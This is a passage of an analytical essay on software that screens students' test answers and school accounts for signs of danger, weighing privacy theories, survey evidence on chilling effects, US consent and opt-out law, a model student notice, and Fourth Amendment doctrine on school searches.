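Companies tend to credit their software for good results and blame their customers for bad ones. Patterson's reply about the Tennessee arrest is an example. He was right that Gaggle didn't arrest anyone. But when Gaggle counts a life saved, a school employee also went to find the student, and often a parent or doctor helped afterward. If the company takes credit for what adults do after an alert, it also has to accept some responsibility when those adults do harm.

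Some harm comes directly from the software. WUSF reported that in Lawrence, Gaggle automatically deleted photography students' pictures that it had wrongly flagged as nudity, before any official had made a decision. Only students who had saved copies elsewhere could prove that the pictures were innocent.

In most of the other cases, the harm would not have happened without both the software's alert and the school's response. The Tennessee girl's friends presumably understood the joke, and without Gaggle no adult might ever have seen it. The software sent one sentence, without the rest of the conversation, to a school that had a legal duty to report threats. A company that sells to schools in Tennessee knows about that duty and could send the surrounding messages along with the flagged one. Before switching the service on, it could also ask the district who will receive an alert at midnight.

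Districts have more control than the companies over what happens after an alert. A school can decide not to punish a student over a suicide alert, to have a counselor speak to the student before anyone calls the police unless the danger is immediate, and not to disclose a student's sexuality when telling parents about the danger. These rules don't require better software, and they would have prevented several of the harms described here.

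## Is privacy lost if a machine does most of the reading?

The software raises no alert about most of the students whose writing it scans. No reviewer opens their text, and they never hear about the scan. Whether these students have lost any privacy depends on what privacy is, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about that.

### The case that little is lost

A student who takes a state test knows that the essay will go to strangers. Human scorers checked essays for signs of danger before any software did.

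Students arguably have more privacy with software than they did with human scoring, when at least one stranger read every essay. If a scoring engine marks the essays and the screening program sends 0.1% of them to reviewers, no person reads the other 99.9% for signs of danger, and many of those may have no human reader at all.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005) that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy". He was defending the National Security Agency's surveillance of Americans. He reasoned that a computer is not a sentient being and that its sifting keeps most private data away from intelligence officers. Similarly, a program that gives an essay a score of 0.02 doesn't judge the student or reveal the essay's contents to anyone.

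Posner needed a separate argument for the data that people do read. He thought the only valid reason to forbid people from reading it was the fear that officials would blackmail or intimidate political enemies, and he considered this danger remote because American government had become "a sieve" and any abuse would come out. Leaks may reassure a citizen who is worried about abuse of power, but not a student whose own secret is leaked, as happened with the Vancouver files. Students also usually have more ordinary reasons than fear of blackmail for not wanting a principal to read something.

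The argument also depends on who would read the writing without the machine. On a state test, a human scorer would, so the comparison favors the software. In account monitoring, usually no adult would read the message. Gaggle monitors about six million students, according to Bryan and Lurye, and its reviewers read about 1.5 items per student in 2024–25, a tiny share of everything the students wrote. Cambium's reviewers read roughly one text for every 90 students in 2022–23.

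*Posner forgets himself* (2005), an early reply on the academic blog Crooked Timber, agreed that computers aren't sentient but added that they can't really do anything by themselves. People decide what the program looks for and who receives the results. Someone at Gaggle once chose to search for the words "gay" and "lesbian", and a student could reasonably object to that choice even if no reviewer opened her work.

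### Written for a scorer, sent to a principal

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that anyone who gathers or passes on information must follow the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a doctor may discuss a patient's illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) wrote that people care most that information "flows appropriately", and she denied that the right to privacy is a right to control personal information or to restrict access to it.

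A set of lecture slides on the theory, *Contextual Integrity*, describes each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and "transmission principles", meaning the conditions under which the information moves. An alert about a test essay differs from ordinary scoring in all of these respects:

| | Scoring the essay | Sending an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The student | The student, and sometimes a parent or friend |
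| Sender | The student | The testing vendor |
| Recipient | A scoring engine, or a scorer who may not see the student's name | State or district officials, a school administrator and often a parent |
| Type of information | How well the student writes | Whether someone is in danger |
| Conditions | The recipient only gives a score | The recipient learns who the student is and has to act |

Contextual integrity answers the objection that the student had already given the essay away. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* notes that the theory can explain how people keep a privacy interest in something they have told a trusted third party. The article describes the theory as perhaps the dominant one among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

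Under the theory, a scan that finds nothing is a less serious loss of privacy because, although the vendor uses the essay for a second purpose, no new person learns anything about the student. On this view, most of the loss comes when a reviewer opens the text or the school receives an alert.

Testing companies have a good reply about alerts too. According to the slides, a flow of information respects privacy if it conforms to "entrenched" norms, and scorers were reporting crisis papers long before software did. But many students probably didn't know about this norm, although scorers did. The norm is also narrower than some current programs. Most people would expect a scorer who read a suicide note to tell someone. Fewer would expect a report about a student who had tried beer, yet Washington State's bidding exhibit lists alcohol use among the things the software should find.

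### Room to think

Neil Richards, an American law professor, is more concerned with what happens before a piece of writing is finished. Richards (2008), in *Intellectual Privacy*, argued that people need freedom to develop ideas in private if they are to have anything interesting to say in public. Richards (2013), in *The Dangers of Surveillance*, divided the theory into two claims:

- The normative claim is that free citizens should be able to make up their own minds, which requires protection for thinking, reading and talking privately with people they trust.
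- The empirical claim is that people who are watched while they do these things avoid ideas that others might find deviant. Surveillance "inclines us to the mainstream and the boring", he wrote.

If monitoring makes students censor themselves, having a machine do the reading changes little. A student who thinks a dark sentence could bring her to the principal's office has a reason to delete it, whether a person or a program sees it first. She doesn't know the program's cutoff for flagging her work, and a human review rate of 0.1% can't reassure her if nobody has told her about it.

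Drafts are particularly exposed. Stanford CIS's *Always Watched* (2015) reports Richards's remark that current technology is designed to create records and preserve drafts. A student who might once have torn up a draft now leaves a copy in a school account.

Richards was writing mainly about governments and adults. He did not argue for a total ban on such surveillance, but he wanted the state to get at least a warrant before doing "the digital equivalent of reading our diaries". A school has more reason than a government to look at how its students think, because it is teaching them. His theory also fits some alarming responses poorly. A student who writes "my uncle touches me" is reporting a crime, not experimenting with an idea as the writer of a poem about death may be. *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a published reply to Richards, calls intellectual privacy too narrow and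 politically fraught to base policy on. It recommends limiting technologies that enable broad and indiscriminate surveillance, which would affect account monitoring far more than the monitoring of a two-hour test.

### The power to look

Both theories are hard to apply to a student who never learns about the scan and whose text nobody opens. The historian Quentin Skinner thinks even this student has lost something, which he would call liberty as well as privacy. In a published interview, Skinner and Marshall trace the idea to Roman law, which defined a slave as someone in the power of a master. A slave whose master never interferes is still a slave, because he depends on the master's goodwill. Skinner applies this to surveillance, arguing that he is less free if someone has the power to read his emails, whether or not they use it.

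Roberts (2015) developed the same thought in *A republican account of the value of privacy*. He distinguished three situations that can follow a loss of privacy: someone interferes with the person, the person knows about the loss but nobody interferes, or the person neither knows nor suffers interference. He argued that the republican idea of domination, meaning subjection to another's unchecked power, explains why privacy is valuable in all three. Most students whose essays the software scans are probably in the third situation.

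Whether this is convincing depends on what freedom is. Thomas Hobbes, whom Skinner treats as the great opponent of the Roman view, came to think that a person is free unless something external stops them from acting. On Hobbes's definition, the student whose essay nobody opened is as free as before.

The Roman view also risks condemning almost everything about childhood. Teachers can open a notebook and parents can open a bedroom door, and few people would call either a tyrant for having that power. Skinner objects to arbitrary power, and he concedes that security may require some surveillance. He requires that people know in advance what is under surveillance, why, and what penalties could follow, and that those who carry it out answer to Parliament as well as to the executive. A state could come close to meeting these conditions for a test by publishing the rubric, naming the recipients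 and banning other uses. A school that can change its monitoring settings at any time without telling anyone does not meet them.

### A test essay, a journal and a midnight draft

The four positions give different answers for different kinds of writing. The table shows how much privacy or freedom each would probably consider lost.

| | State test essay | Class journal the teacher called confidential | Unshared draft at midnight |
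|---|---|---|---|
| Machine sifting is harmless | None unless a person reads it | None unless a person reads it | None unless a person reads it |
| Contextual integrity | Little from the scan, more from an alert | A great deal if the text reaches anyone but the teacher | A great deal if it reaches anyone, since the student sent it to nobody |
| Intellectual privacy | Little, since the essay is finished work | A great deal, since the student is thinking on paper for one trusted reader | The most, since the student is still working out what to say |
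| Freedom from another's power | Some, but rules can limit it | More, since the promise hides the power | The most, since the power extends to private hours |

Scanning the test essay is the easiest of the three to defend, because the student wrote it for an outside reader and the scan covers nothing else.

When school staff share what a student wrote in a journal, much of the harm comes from breaking a promise of confidentiality. At Edward Little High School in Maine, teachers sometimes took disturbing passages from student journals to the guidance office. The guidance director, Sandra Milne, told the Sun Journal this was very difficult because teachers had told students that the journals were open-ended and confidential. She thought her office had dealt with fewer than five such cases that year, usually involving a student the staff were already concerned about. The students could have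 felt betrayed even though no software was involved.

Monitoring software can cause a teacher to break a promise of confidentiality without knowing it. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised a student confidentiality for an assignment related to mental health, and Gaggle alerted school officials to something private the student had disclosed. A classmate told the school board that no one in the class, including the teacher, had known the district was trying out Gaggle. The board voted to stop using it in 2023, Bryan and Lurye reported. In the Vancouver files, they also found a transgender student's account of slurs and racist bullying, written in answer to a survey form that asked for "the whole truth" and falsely promised confidentiality. Teachers can avoid making a false promise by telling students at the start that confidentiality doesn't cover danger.

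The midnight draft arises only with account monitoring, and monitoring it is the hardest to justify under three of the four positions. It may also do the most good there, since a student alone at midnight has no teacher nearby to notice that something is wrong. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Bryan and Lurye that open free expression "really can't happen on the school system's computers". That rule is fair for a student who has another computer, but a district in Owasso, Oklahoma, refused when a father with privacy concerns asked whether his daughter could use her own laptop at school.

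### What people do when they know

The best measurement of a chilling effect comes from a study of adults reading Wikipedia. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of the National Security Agency's internet surveillance. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as "dirty bomb", which had more than 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, then compared their levels and slopes to avoid mistaking an existing rise or fall for an effect. Views dropped by nearly 30%, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), and by more for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive.

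This counts against Posner's argument, because many of these readers seem to have stopped reading about lawful subjects once they knew that the agency could monitor them, even though hardly any of them can have had an intelligence officer looking at what they read. Other events around June 2013 could have contributed to the drop, and Penney counted page views, not people. The study also can't show how much a 14-year-old would leave out of a monitored essay.

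Research on students is more relevant to the question, but the evidence is weaker. *Smart technology in the classroom* (2020), a review of classroom technology, describes a survey by Dawson in which students said that surveillance by their institution affected their browsing, their range of topics and their writing style. Students who didn't know which measures the institution used still heavily regulated their own behavior. If that is typical, a school can't avoid a chilling effect by withholding the details of its monitoring.

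In an early CDT survey, 58% of students who said their school used monitoring software agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because of it, according to CSBA's *Reports highlight concerns with increased monitoring of student activity online*. Education Week reported that in 2022 about half agreed with a similar statement, and about 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. CDT found that more than six in ten students with a learning difference or physical disability were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts online when they knew they were being monitored.

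It is easy to read too much into these answers. Plenty of teenagers would keep their true thoughts out of a school account even if nobody scanned it, and those who are careful about what they search for may just be avoiding games in class. The more serious worry is that students will stop looking for help. Collins, Park and colleagues (2021), in *The Privacy and Equity Implications of Using Self-Harm Monitoring Technologies*, warned that students might hesitate to search for resources they need, and CDT listed this among the effects its survey had found.

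After she found out about Gaggle, Zoe Reiland, the Owasso student whose father had asked about the laptop, stopped searching for anything personal on her school Chromebook, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. Another student's parent said their child talked less in class and often didn't take part in online schoolwork after a monitoring tool led to a report about the child, according to K-12 Dive. Individual stories can't show how common such reactions are, but they make the survey answers more believable.

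Other students keep writing but do it elsewhere. The Vancouver counselor who told Bryan and Lurye about flagged students' workarounds also said Gaggle was good for catching suicide and self-harm. Evidently many students don't bother with a workaround, or don't think of one when they are upset. Students who use workarounds may be the ones who plan ahead, and they could include a student who is carefully planning suicide.

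All of this evidence comes from monitoring of web use, online activity or accounts. Nobody seems to have studied whether students write differently on a test when they know their responses are screened. A state could find out fairly cheaply by introducing a clear notice in randomly chosen districts a year before the rest, then comparing what students wrote about, their scores and the number of alerts. In the classroom, *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) found that students worried about unnecessary pressure and judgment from AI monitoring, while teachers thought it could help if they already had a good relationship with the student. However, that study concerned help with learning, and test-takers have no relationship with the scorer.

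### Students who want to be read

Burkhardt and colleagues see tests as a way for students to disclose distress, and some students do want an adult to see what they have written. A middle school student in the Highline district, near Seattle, who was possibly being trafficked, used the account-monitoring software Gaggle to communicate with school staff. Former superintendent Susan Enfield told Bryan and Lurye that the student knew a staff member was reading, and that this was "that student's way of asking for help".

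This student does not appear to have lost any privacy. The message went where the student wanted, and an adult who declined to read it out of respect for privacy would have done real harm. The point is stronger for machine-scored tests, because a student who writes "please help me" may be imagining a human reader, and without screening there may not be one.

Nobody knows how many alarming responses are messages of this kind. Cambium's rubric has a category for specific, serious requests for help, so the company could publish how many alerts fall into it. That count would be a rough minimum, since a student who writes only "I wish I was dead" may also hope someone will respond. But a student may want to tell a stranger because the stranger doesn't know her family, and she would be dismayed to learn that the school had read her sentence to her father.

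Some students' wish to be heard is a good reason to read the essays, but not to read them secretly. If students know that someone will look, those who want help lose nothing and may even write more plainly, while those who want privacy can leave the subject out. Secrecy helps only with students who would hold something back if they knew. Some of them may be in serious danger, so openness carries a risk of missing them. That risk would be smaller if the test ended by asking whether the student would like an adult to get in touch. The question would also reach students who need help but would never think of asking for it in an essay on another subject.

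## Can students and parents refuse, and what must they be told?

In some American states, parents can keep their child out of a state test. It is much harder to refuse only the search for signs of danger, because the refusal forms cover the whole test. Where a school monitors student accounts, parents may be unable to refuse any of the monitoring.

### What makes consent valid

Consent is valid if the person knows what they are agreeing to, can understand and weigh it, and can refuse without serious consequences. For response screening, they need to know that software will search the student's answer, that a stranger may read it, and that an administrator may then question the student and call their parents.

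When a test is compulsory, students and parents have no real choice, however well they are informed. The Indiana Department of Education's *2025-2026 Indiana Assessments Policy Manual* says state law requires every full-time student in a public, charter or state-accredited private school to take the state tests. An Indiana parent's signature on a form about screening would prove only that the parent had seen the form, since the child would take the test either way.

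Students often need a school account to receive assignments and hand in work, so a parent who rejects the terms of use gives up part of the child's schooling. Some monitoring also affects people who were not asked for consent. Student Privacy Compass, a website on student data, notes that monitoring on a school's take-home internet hotspot may capture what the rest of the household does online.

The law generally lets parents decide for a child who is too young to understand the choice, but their agreement can't make a compulsory test voluntary.

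### Does federal law require a parent's permission?

The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) is the American law that comes closest to requiring consent. In *Student Privacy's Student Neglect*, Zeide (2025) traces it to parents' objections to psychological testing in schools. In 1973 a Pennsylvania mother won a court order against a questionnaire meant to identify future drug users among eighth-graders and send them to compulsory therapy. One question asked whether the student felt loved by his parents. Senator Orrin Hatch added a consent requirement to the law in 1978.

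Under the U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education § 1232h* (2011), a school needs a parent's written consent before it requires a student, as part of a federally supported program, "to submit to a survey, analysis, or evaluation that reveals" information on any of eight topics. These include mental or psychological problems, sexual behavior, illegal or self-incriminating behavior, and criticism of close relatives. If participation is voluntary, notice and a chance to opt out are generally enough, according to Sallay and Vance's *FAQs*, a guide for school administrators.

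The argument that PPRA's consent requirement covers response screening rests on the words "analysis" and "reveals". A program that scores every answer for signs of severe depression performs an analysis in the ordinary sense, and an alert reveals a psychological problem to people who didn't know about it. State tests are probably also part of a federally supported program. Sallay and Vance write that a school using the SAT or ACT as its federally required test must get consent for the accompanying personal questionnaire. PPRA's exception for academic tests applies to its marketing rules, not to its consent requirement.

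The argument against requiring consent is based on the purpose of the test. A federal regulation, reproduced by Montana State University, requires consent for psychological testing "in which the primary purpose is to reveal" protected information. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defines such a test as one that is "designed to elicit" attitudes or feelings and is not directly related to academic instruction. A state writing test is meant to measure writing, so a student who answers a question about recycling with a plea for help has volunteered the information.

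That regulation matches an older version of the law, which covered psychiatric and psychological examination, testing and treatment. Congress replaced those terms in 1994 with "survey, analysis, or evaluation", and the current text does not contain the words "primary purpose". Even under the regulation, much depends on whether the screening is part of the test or a second analysis of the same answer, because finding students in danger is a side purpose of the test but the only purpose of a second analysis.

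The second description seems more accurate for Cambium's program, because the scoring engine works without it. But the law restricts what a student must "submit to", and a court could easily decide that a student submits only to the test, not to everything the company later does with the answer. A parent who sued over the screening of an ordinary essay question would probably lose, though no court appears to have decided the point. PPRA leaves enforcement to the education secretary, who can cut off funding only after efforts to secure voluntary compliance have failed.

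The same reading of PPRA could cover account monitoring for suicide risk, since that monitoring has no academic purpose. The parent would still have to show that the school required it as part of a federally supported program.

If PPRA applied to response screening, schools would need a signed form for every child. Children whose parents forgot to return the form would go unscreened, along with those whose parents refused.

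### Questions that invite a confession

A parent's case is stronger when the test question itself asks for something personal. In 1995, four Indiana lawmakers and two parent-led groups asked a judge to block the essay portion of a new state test, which more than 200,000 students in the third, sixth and tenth grades were due to take the following March. They called 27 of the questions "psychologically intrusive" (Coles, 1995, *Suit Argues Essay Questions on Test In Ind. Are 'Psychologically Intrusive'*). Their lawyer said students had to describe themselves and explain their position on issues such as feminism. The state education department replied that two committees had approved the questions.

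Critics of the test also alleged that the scoring company had returned several papers from a pilot because they contained "veiled or explicit" signs of abuse, and that the papers then went to local school administrators. Ramona Mays, a parent who had founded one of the groups, asked how a scorer could decide that a paper showed such signs. She feared that a child's answer to a test question could lead to a visit from social services. Human readers had picked out those papers, but the same objection would apply to software.

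In 2012, New Jersey asked roughly 4,000 third-graders to write about a secret they had kept. According to a news report reposted by the blog Big Education Ape, it was a trial question that didn't count toward students' scores. A state spokesman refused to give the exact wording because some students hadn't yet taken the test. PPRA would probably not have helped a parent who wanted to see the question beforehand, because parents' right under the law to inspect instructional material doesn't cover academic tests.

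That question asked students to tell the state a secret, so a child who reveals abuse in answering it has not volunteered the information in the way that a child who reveals it in an essay about recycling has. The question comes close to being "designed to elicit" feelings, although the state could reply that learning to write a personal narrative is academic instruction.

Sallay and Vance advise schools to ask what each survey question is for and whether a less personal one would work. For example, asking students whether they know an adult they could talk to after a sexual assault is much less personal than asking whether they have been assaulted. Test writers could use the same check. The prompt "Write about a surprise" tests much the same skills as "Write about a secret" and is less likely to lead a child to reveal something they will regret sharing.

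### Utah's consent rules

Utah, where Cambium screens the state tests, has stricter consent rules than the federal government. Utah Code's *Activities prohibited without prior written consent* (2024) requires a parent's written consent for any survey, analysis or evaluation whose "purpose or effect" is to cause a student to reveal protected information, including mental or psychological problems. A Jordan School District policy (2000) covers only an "evident intended effect".

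The Utah statute also sets conditions for valid consent. Parents must generally receive written notice two weeks ahead, explaining what information the school wants, why, and who will have access. A general form signed at enrollment doesn't count as consent. Parents can withdraw their consent in writing, and the school may not reward students for taking part or penalize them for declining.

Schools that screen students for mental health problems must follow further rules. The Utah State Board of Education's *Mental Health Screeners*, a regulation last changed in August 2026, defines a screener as a "systematic tool" that identifies whether a student has, or is at risk of having, mental health issues. The definition leaves out diagnostic tools and teachers' observation of behavior. A school must:

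- get the parent's consent no more than eight weeks before the screening, on a separate form;
- explain that the screening is optional and is not a diagnosis;
- list the data it may collect and everyone who may receive it;
- dispose of the data within three years.

The state's list of approved screeners must also include each screener's typical level of false positives, but this rule does not require any testing vendor to give parents that figure.

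Cambium's program fits the definition of a screener rather well. It is systematic, it looks for severe depression and suicidal thoughts, and nobody uses it for diagnosis. But the regulation is about screeners that districts choose to adopt with state approval and funding, not a check built into the state's own test.

The consent statute doesn't clearly apply either, because a program that reads a finished answer doesn't cause the student to write anything. The state board's guidance to districts, *2024 H.B. 182* (2024), describes the law as covering an evaluation that "solicits" protected information. The statute itself preserves students' ability to express sentiments spontaneously.

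When a Utah teenager reports suicidal thoughts on an approved questionnaire, a parent has therefore agreed in writing and received a list of who will receive the information. Neither law clearly guarantees this consent and notice when a teenager types the same thoughts into the RISE test, although the school will act on them in either case.

The law can reasonably require less consent when the school didn't ask the question, but that doesn't justify telling the family less about who sees the answer, how often the program is wrong, or when the school deletes the record. Utah could extend these three disclosure requirements to tests without making schools get parents' permission.

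### When the school consents for the parent

The children's online privacy law COPPA requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. As Zeide explains, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, lets a school consent on the parents' behalf if the company uses the information only for educational purposes. This saves teachers from collecting a consent form for every reading app, but it offers much less protection against monitoring, because the school that wants to monitor the children also consents to it.

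The Federal Trade Commission revised its COPPA rule in 2025. It had proposed adding a provision to the rule that would let schools consent on parents' behalf under certain conditions, but left it out because the education department was planning changes to the FERPA regulations. Schools and companies still rely on the older guidance.

Under the revised rule, a company needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The commission said disclosing it to train AI is not integral. The new consent requirement may not affect a testing company that trains its own model on answers it already holds, because the company is not disclosing them to anyone else. The rule also requires a written policy on how long the company keeps the information.

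### Opting out in practice

Oregon parents can opt their children out of the state's English and mathematics tests. The Corvallis School District's *Opt-out Parental Notification* offers these students supervised study time instead, and warns parents that they may lose valuable information about their child's progress.

Parents in Washington State can also refuse tests, but the Washington Educational Research Association's *Protocol and Form for Parent/Student Refusal* (2026) advises staff to discuss opting out only if a student or parent directly asks whether it is possible. If a student opts out, the school's results count them as not having met the standard, and a high school student also loses one possible route to graduation. Schools don't have to provide other lessons during the test.

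Washington's form has boxes only for entire tests, such as English or science, so it gives parents no way to request the English score without the screening. A company could probably exclude one student's answers from the screening easily, since each answer carries an identifier, but a human scorer who saw an alarming response would still have to report it.

In Lawrence, Kansas, a father tried to opt his son out of Gaggle, which the district used to monitor school accounts. The principal of Free State High School told him she had no power to allow it. He wrote to district administrators and school board members and waited more than two weeks for a reply, according to The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit*. The deputy superintendent and the board's president at the time both told him opting out was not possible. Students who are suing the district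 say it had told families it would allow opt-outs on request.

Lawrence later replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. The school board didn't vote on the change because the price was below the level that requires approval. The district's lawyers argued in court that it had stopped using Gaggle, but didn't mention the new product until reporters asked. If a district doesn't announce such changes, parents who object to monitoring can't know which product is being used.

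A parent's right to opt out of screening also has a serious drawback, because a parent who is abusing a child has the most to gain from opting out. A state could reduce this danger by letting parents opt out of checks for depression or drug use but not checks for abuse. These checks would be hard to separate well, since the same passage may contain signs of all three.

### The child's own say

The PPRA gives its rights to parents until the student turns 18 or becomes legally independent. Zeide argues that most "student privacy" laws protect the interests of parents and schools, and that students may need privacy from both. She wants the law to recognize students' growing ability to make their own decisions.

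One way to do that is to ask for the child's assent. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Additional DoEd Regulations* tells researchers that PPRA requires a child's assent as well as a parent's permission. The statute mentions only the parent's consent, so the university requires more than the law does. Its approach is better for children, who may understand enough to object long before they are old enough to consent.

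The weight an objection deserves depends on the student's maturity and on the danger. A third-grader can understand that an adult may read what they write and try to help, but probably can't foresee an abuse investigation, as a 16-year-old often can. Even so, a school could reasonably override a 16-year-old whose reason for objecting to screening is that she plans to kill herself. It would have a much weaker case if a student of the same age objected to having her old drafts searched for signs that she had tried beer.

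The student's wishes matter again once the school has received an alert. The Jordan district's rule is to always tell the parents, so the decision doesn't depend on an administrator's guess about a family, as it does under Oregon's "if appropriate," and no parent finds out months later that the school knew about a suicide threat. But the rule can endanger a child whose parent is violent or would punish what the child wrote. Zeide gives the example of a nonbinary student whose parents don't know and would disapprove, and cites research linking family rejection with suicide attempts, so a call home to prevent a suicide could make one more likely.

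Utah's consent statute is more careful than Jordan's memo about notifying parents. School employees must notify a parent without delay if they believe there is a serious threat to a student's well-being. But once someone reports the matter to the state's child protection division, the division becomes responsible for telling the parent about any investigation, and it may hold off if it decides that telling the parent would endanger the student.

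Oregon's approach can also protect a child from a dangerous parent, but schools may treat two students who write the same sentence differently because their administrators disagree about what is appropriate. Under a better rule, staff would tell parents about a risk of suicide the same day unless the student gave them reason to think that home is unsafe. Staff could ask the student what would happen if they called home. A counselor and an administrator could decide together not to call, and write down why.

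### What schools tell families now

The clearest explanations of screening are in documents written for staff. ETS gives supervisors of California's English proficiency test a list of nine kinds of worrying response, from suicide to bullying, and explains how alerts reach the district. Its instructions on these responses include no wording for telling students about the screening. Oregon describes its crisis alert process in an appendix to a test administration manual.

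The Washington association says administrators should tell students and parents what each test does and how schools will use the results. That explanation should include screening for alarming responses, which Washington's education office wants its testing contractor to do. But the benefits the association lists for parents are about teaching, practice and graduation.

Some notices could mislead parents. In its *Student Data Collection Notice* (2023), Utah Arts Academy promises a separate consent form before it collects certain sensitive information through a psychological test, survey, analysis or evaluation. A parent could easily conclude that nobody will search the child's writing for signs of depression without such a form.

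Utah law also requires every school's data notice to include a sentence urging families to learn about the benefits and risks of data collection and "make choices regarding student data accordingly", according to the Utah State Board of Education's *Student Data Collection Notice*. That advice is of little use to a family that has no choice about screening.

Even when students can refuse, they may not realize it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Dept of Ed* quotes federal guidance on the personal questionnaires attached to college admissions tests. Teachers and students had told the Department of Education that the voluntary nature of these questionnaires "is not well understood", and students had to decline one question after another.

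Sallay and Vance explain that PPRA notices must go directly to parents by email, post or hand, whereas a school can put its FERPA notice on a website or in a handbook. Direct notice is better for screening, because few parents will search a handbook for a practice they have never heard of. A good time to send it is before a test, with a notice like the Oregon Department of Education's *30-Day Notice for Oregon's Statewide Assessment of English Language Arts and Mathematics*.

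### What people want

No survey seems to have asked whether students know about response screening or want it. The nearest evidence is about schools that monitor students' public social media posts. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity* (Burke, Triplett and colleagues, 2024) reports an online survey of 529 people from October 2019. Respondents rated their support from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

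| Group | Number | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults aged 18 to 22 | 206 | 3.84 |
| Parents | 205 | 4.91 |
| Teachers | 77 | 4.92 |
| School administrators | 41 | 4.76 |

The adults who decide on monitoring liked it more than young adults did, the group who had most recently been students. Young adults also saw less benefit and more risk in it, and some worried that it would damage trust between students and schools. Their average doesn't show how divided they were, since many were strongly for or strongly against monitoring. Across all the groups, supporters tended to mention safety, while opponents doubted that monitoring worked or worried about privacy and discrimination.

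The respondents were paid members of online survey panels, not a random sample, and hardly any of the young adults can have been children at the time. People might also accept the screening of a test essay more readily than the monitoring of their social media. Still, the survey shows that a school can't assume students agree just because their parents do.

### Would telling students defeat the purpose?

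A school can tell students that it screens their writing without telling them which phrases raise the score. Some students would still leave things out of their writing, most likely those planning violence against others, who gain nothing from being found out.

Many distressed students, by contrast, will tell an adult who asks openly, as the British MAPSS researchers did. Utah's approved screeners also depend on students answering questions they know are about mental health.

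A notice could cause other problems. Some students might type a threat to see what happens, and an anxious child might worry about the warning instead of the essay. A state could test different wordings on a small group first and compare the number of false alarms.

Screening is unlikely to stay secret anyway. After a school calls in one student over a test answer, that student's friends will know about the screening, and many others will soon hear of it. Those who don't will tend to be students with fewer friends, whom a school should be especially reluctant to catch unawares.

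### A model notice

A state could show students this notice on the screen before a test begins:

> A computer program will check what you write on this test for signs that you or someone else is in danger. If it finds any, a person will read your answer and may send it to your school with your name. Someone at school will then talk with you, and will usually tell your parents or guardians unless that could put you in danger. This will not change your score. You do not have to write about anything private, and if you make up a story, you can say so. It may be a day or more before anyone reads your answer, so if you need help now, tell an adult you trust, or call or text 988.

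The first sentence covers everything a student types, including notes that might seem private. The second is there because students may assume that a stranger who scores the test can't identify them.

A student who is afraid of someone at home can use the sentence about parents to decide what to write. That sentence has to match what the school does, so a district that always calls home would have to say "will tell" and drop the exception. The promise about scores likewise requires the state to keep alerts separate from marking.

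Students can't refuse a compulsory test, but they can decide how much to reveal in it, as the fifth sentence states. Inviting them to label fiction may also prevent some false alarms. Reviewers shouldn't treat the label as proof, because a frightened student could use it to take back something true.

The last sentence is for a student who writes a plea for help and waits for an answer. The program may miss the plea, or an alert may sit unread over a weekend.

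Younger children need a shorter explanation, such as "If you write that someone is hurting you, a grown-up may read it and try to help." Teachers could read it aloud, and students still learning English should get it in their own language.

The version for parents should add who receives an alert, how long each recipient keeps it, whether the company uses students' answers to train its software, and how to correct a mistake. If parents can refuse the test or the screening, the notice should explain this and include the form for refusing.

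## Does the US Constitution limit the monitoring?

The Constitution probably allows a state to screen test answers for signs of danger, as long as the purpose is to help students, not to collect evidence for the police. Continuous monitoring of school accounts is easier to challenge. No court seems to have decided whether either practice is constitutional, although a lawsuit over account monitoring in Lawrence, Kansas, is due to go to trial in January 2027.

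Two parts of the Constitution matter most. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the First Amendment protects speech.

### Whose searches count

Both amendments restrict only the government, which includes public schools, so a private school can scan its students' essays without raising a constitutional question. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Vernonia School District 47J v. Acton* (1995) that private school teachers use power delegated by parents, which the Constitution doesn't limit. Families at private schools have to rely on their contract with the school and on non-constitutional law.

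The Fourth Amendment covers a private company, such as a testing vendor or monitoring company, when it searches as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to railroads that drug-tested their workers under federal rules. In *Vernonia*, an independent laboratory analyzed students' urine, and the Court still treated the testing as the school district's search.

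On that reasoning, a company that screens a state test because its contract requires alerts is almost certainly acting for the state. It would have a stronger argument that it was acting on its own if it screened an admissions test that a student signed up for privately. The Fourth Amendment could therefore apply to a company's screening of one test but not another.

### Searches with and without suspicion

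The basic rule for public schools comes from the search of a girl's purse. In 1980 a New Jersey teacher caught two students smoking in a school bathroom, and one of them, a 14-year-old known in court as T.L.O., denied it. An assistant vice principal opened her purse and found cigarettes and rolling papers. He kept looking until he found marijuana and letters that implicated her in dealing. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985) that school officials need neither a warrant nor probable cause, the level of evidence that police usually need. Their search only has to be reasonable, in two respects:

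- It must be "justified at its inception", which normally means that officials have reasonable grounds to expect evidence that the student broke the law or a school rule.
- Its scope must fit its purpose, and it must not be too intrusive for the student's age and sex and the nature of the offense.

Automated screening fails the first requirement if a court applies it literally. Nobody suspects any particular student when the software reads 100,000 essays, and a student who is thinking about suicide hasn't broken a rule.

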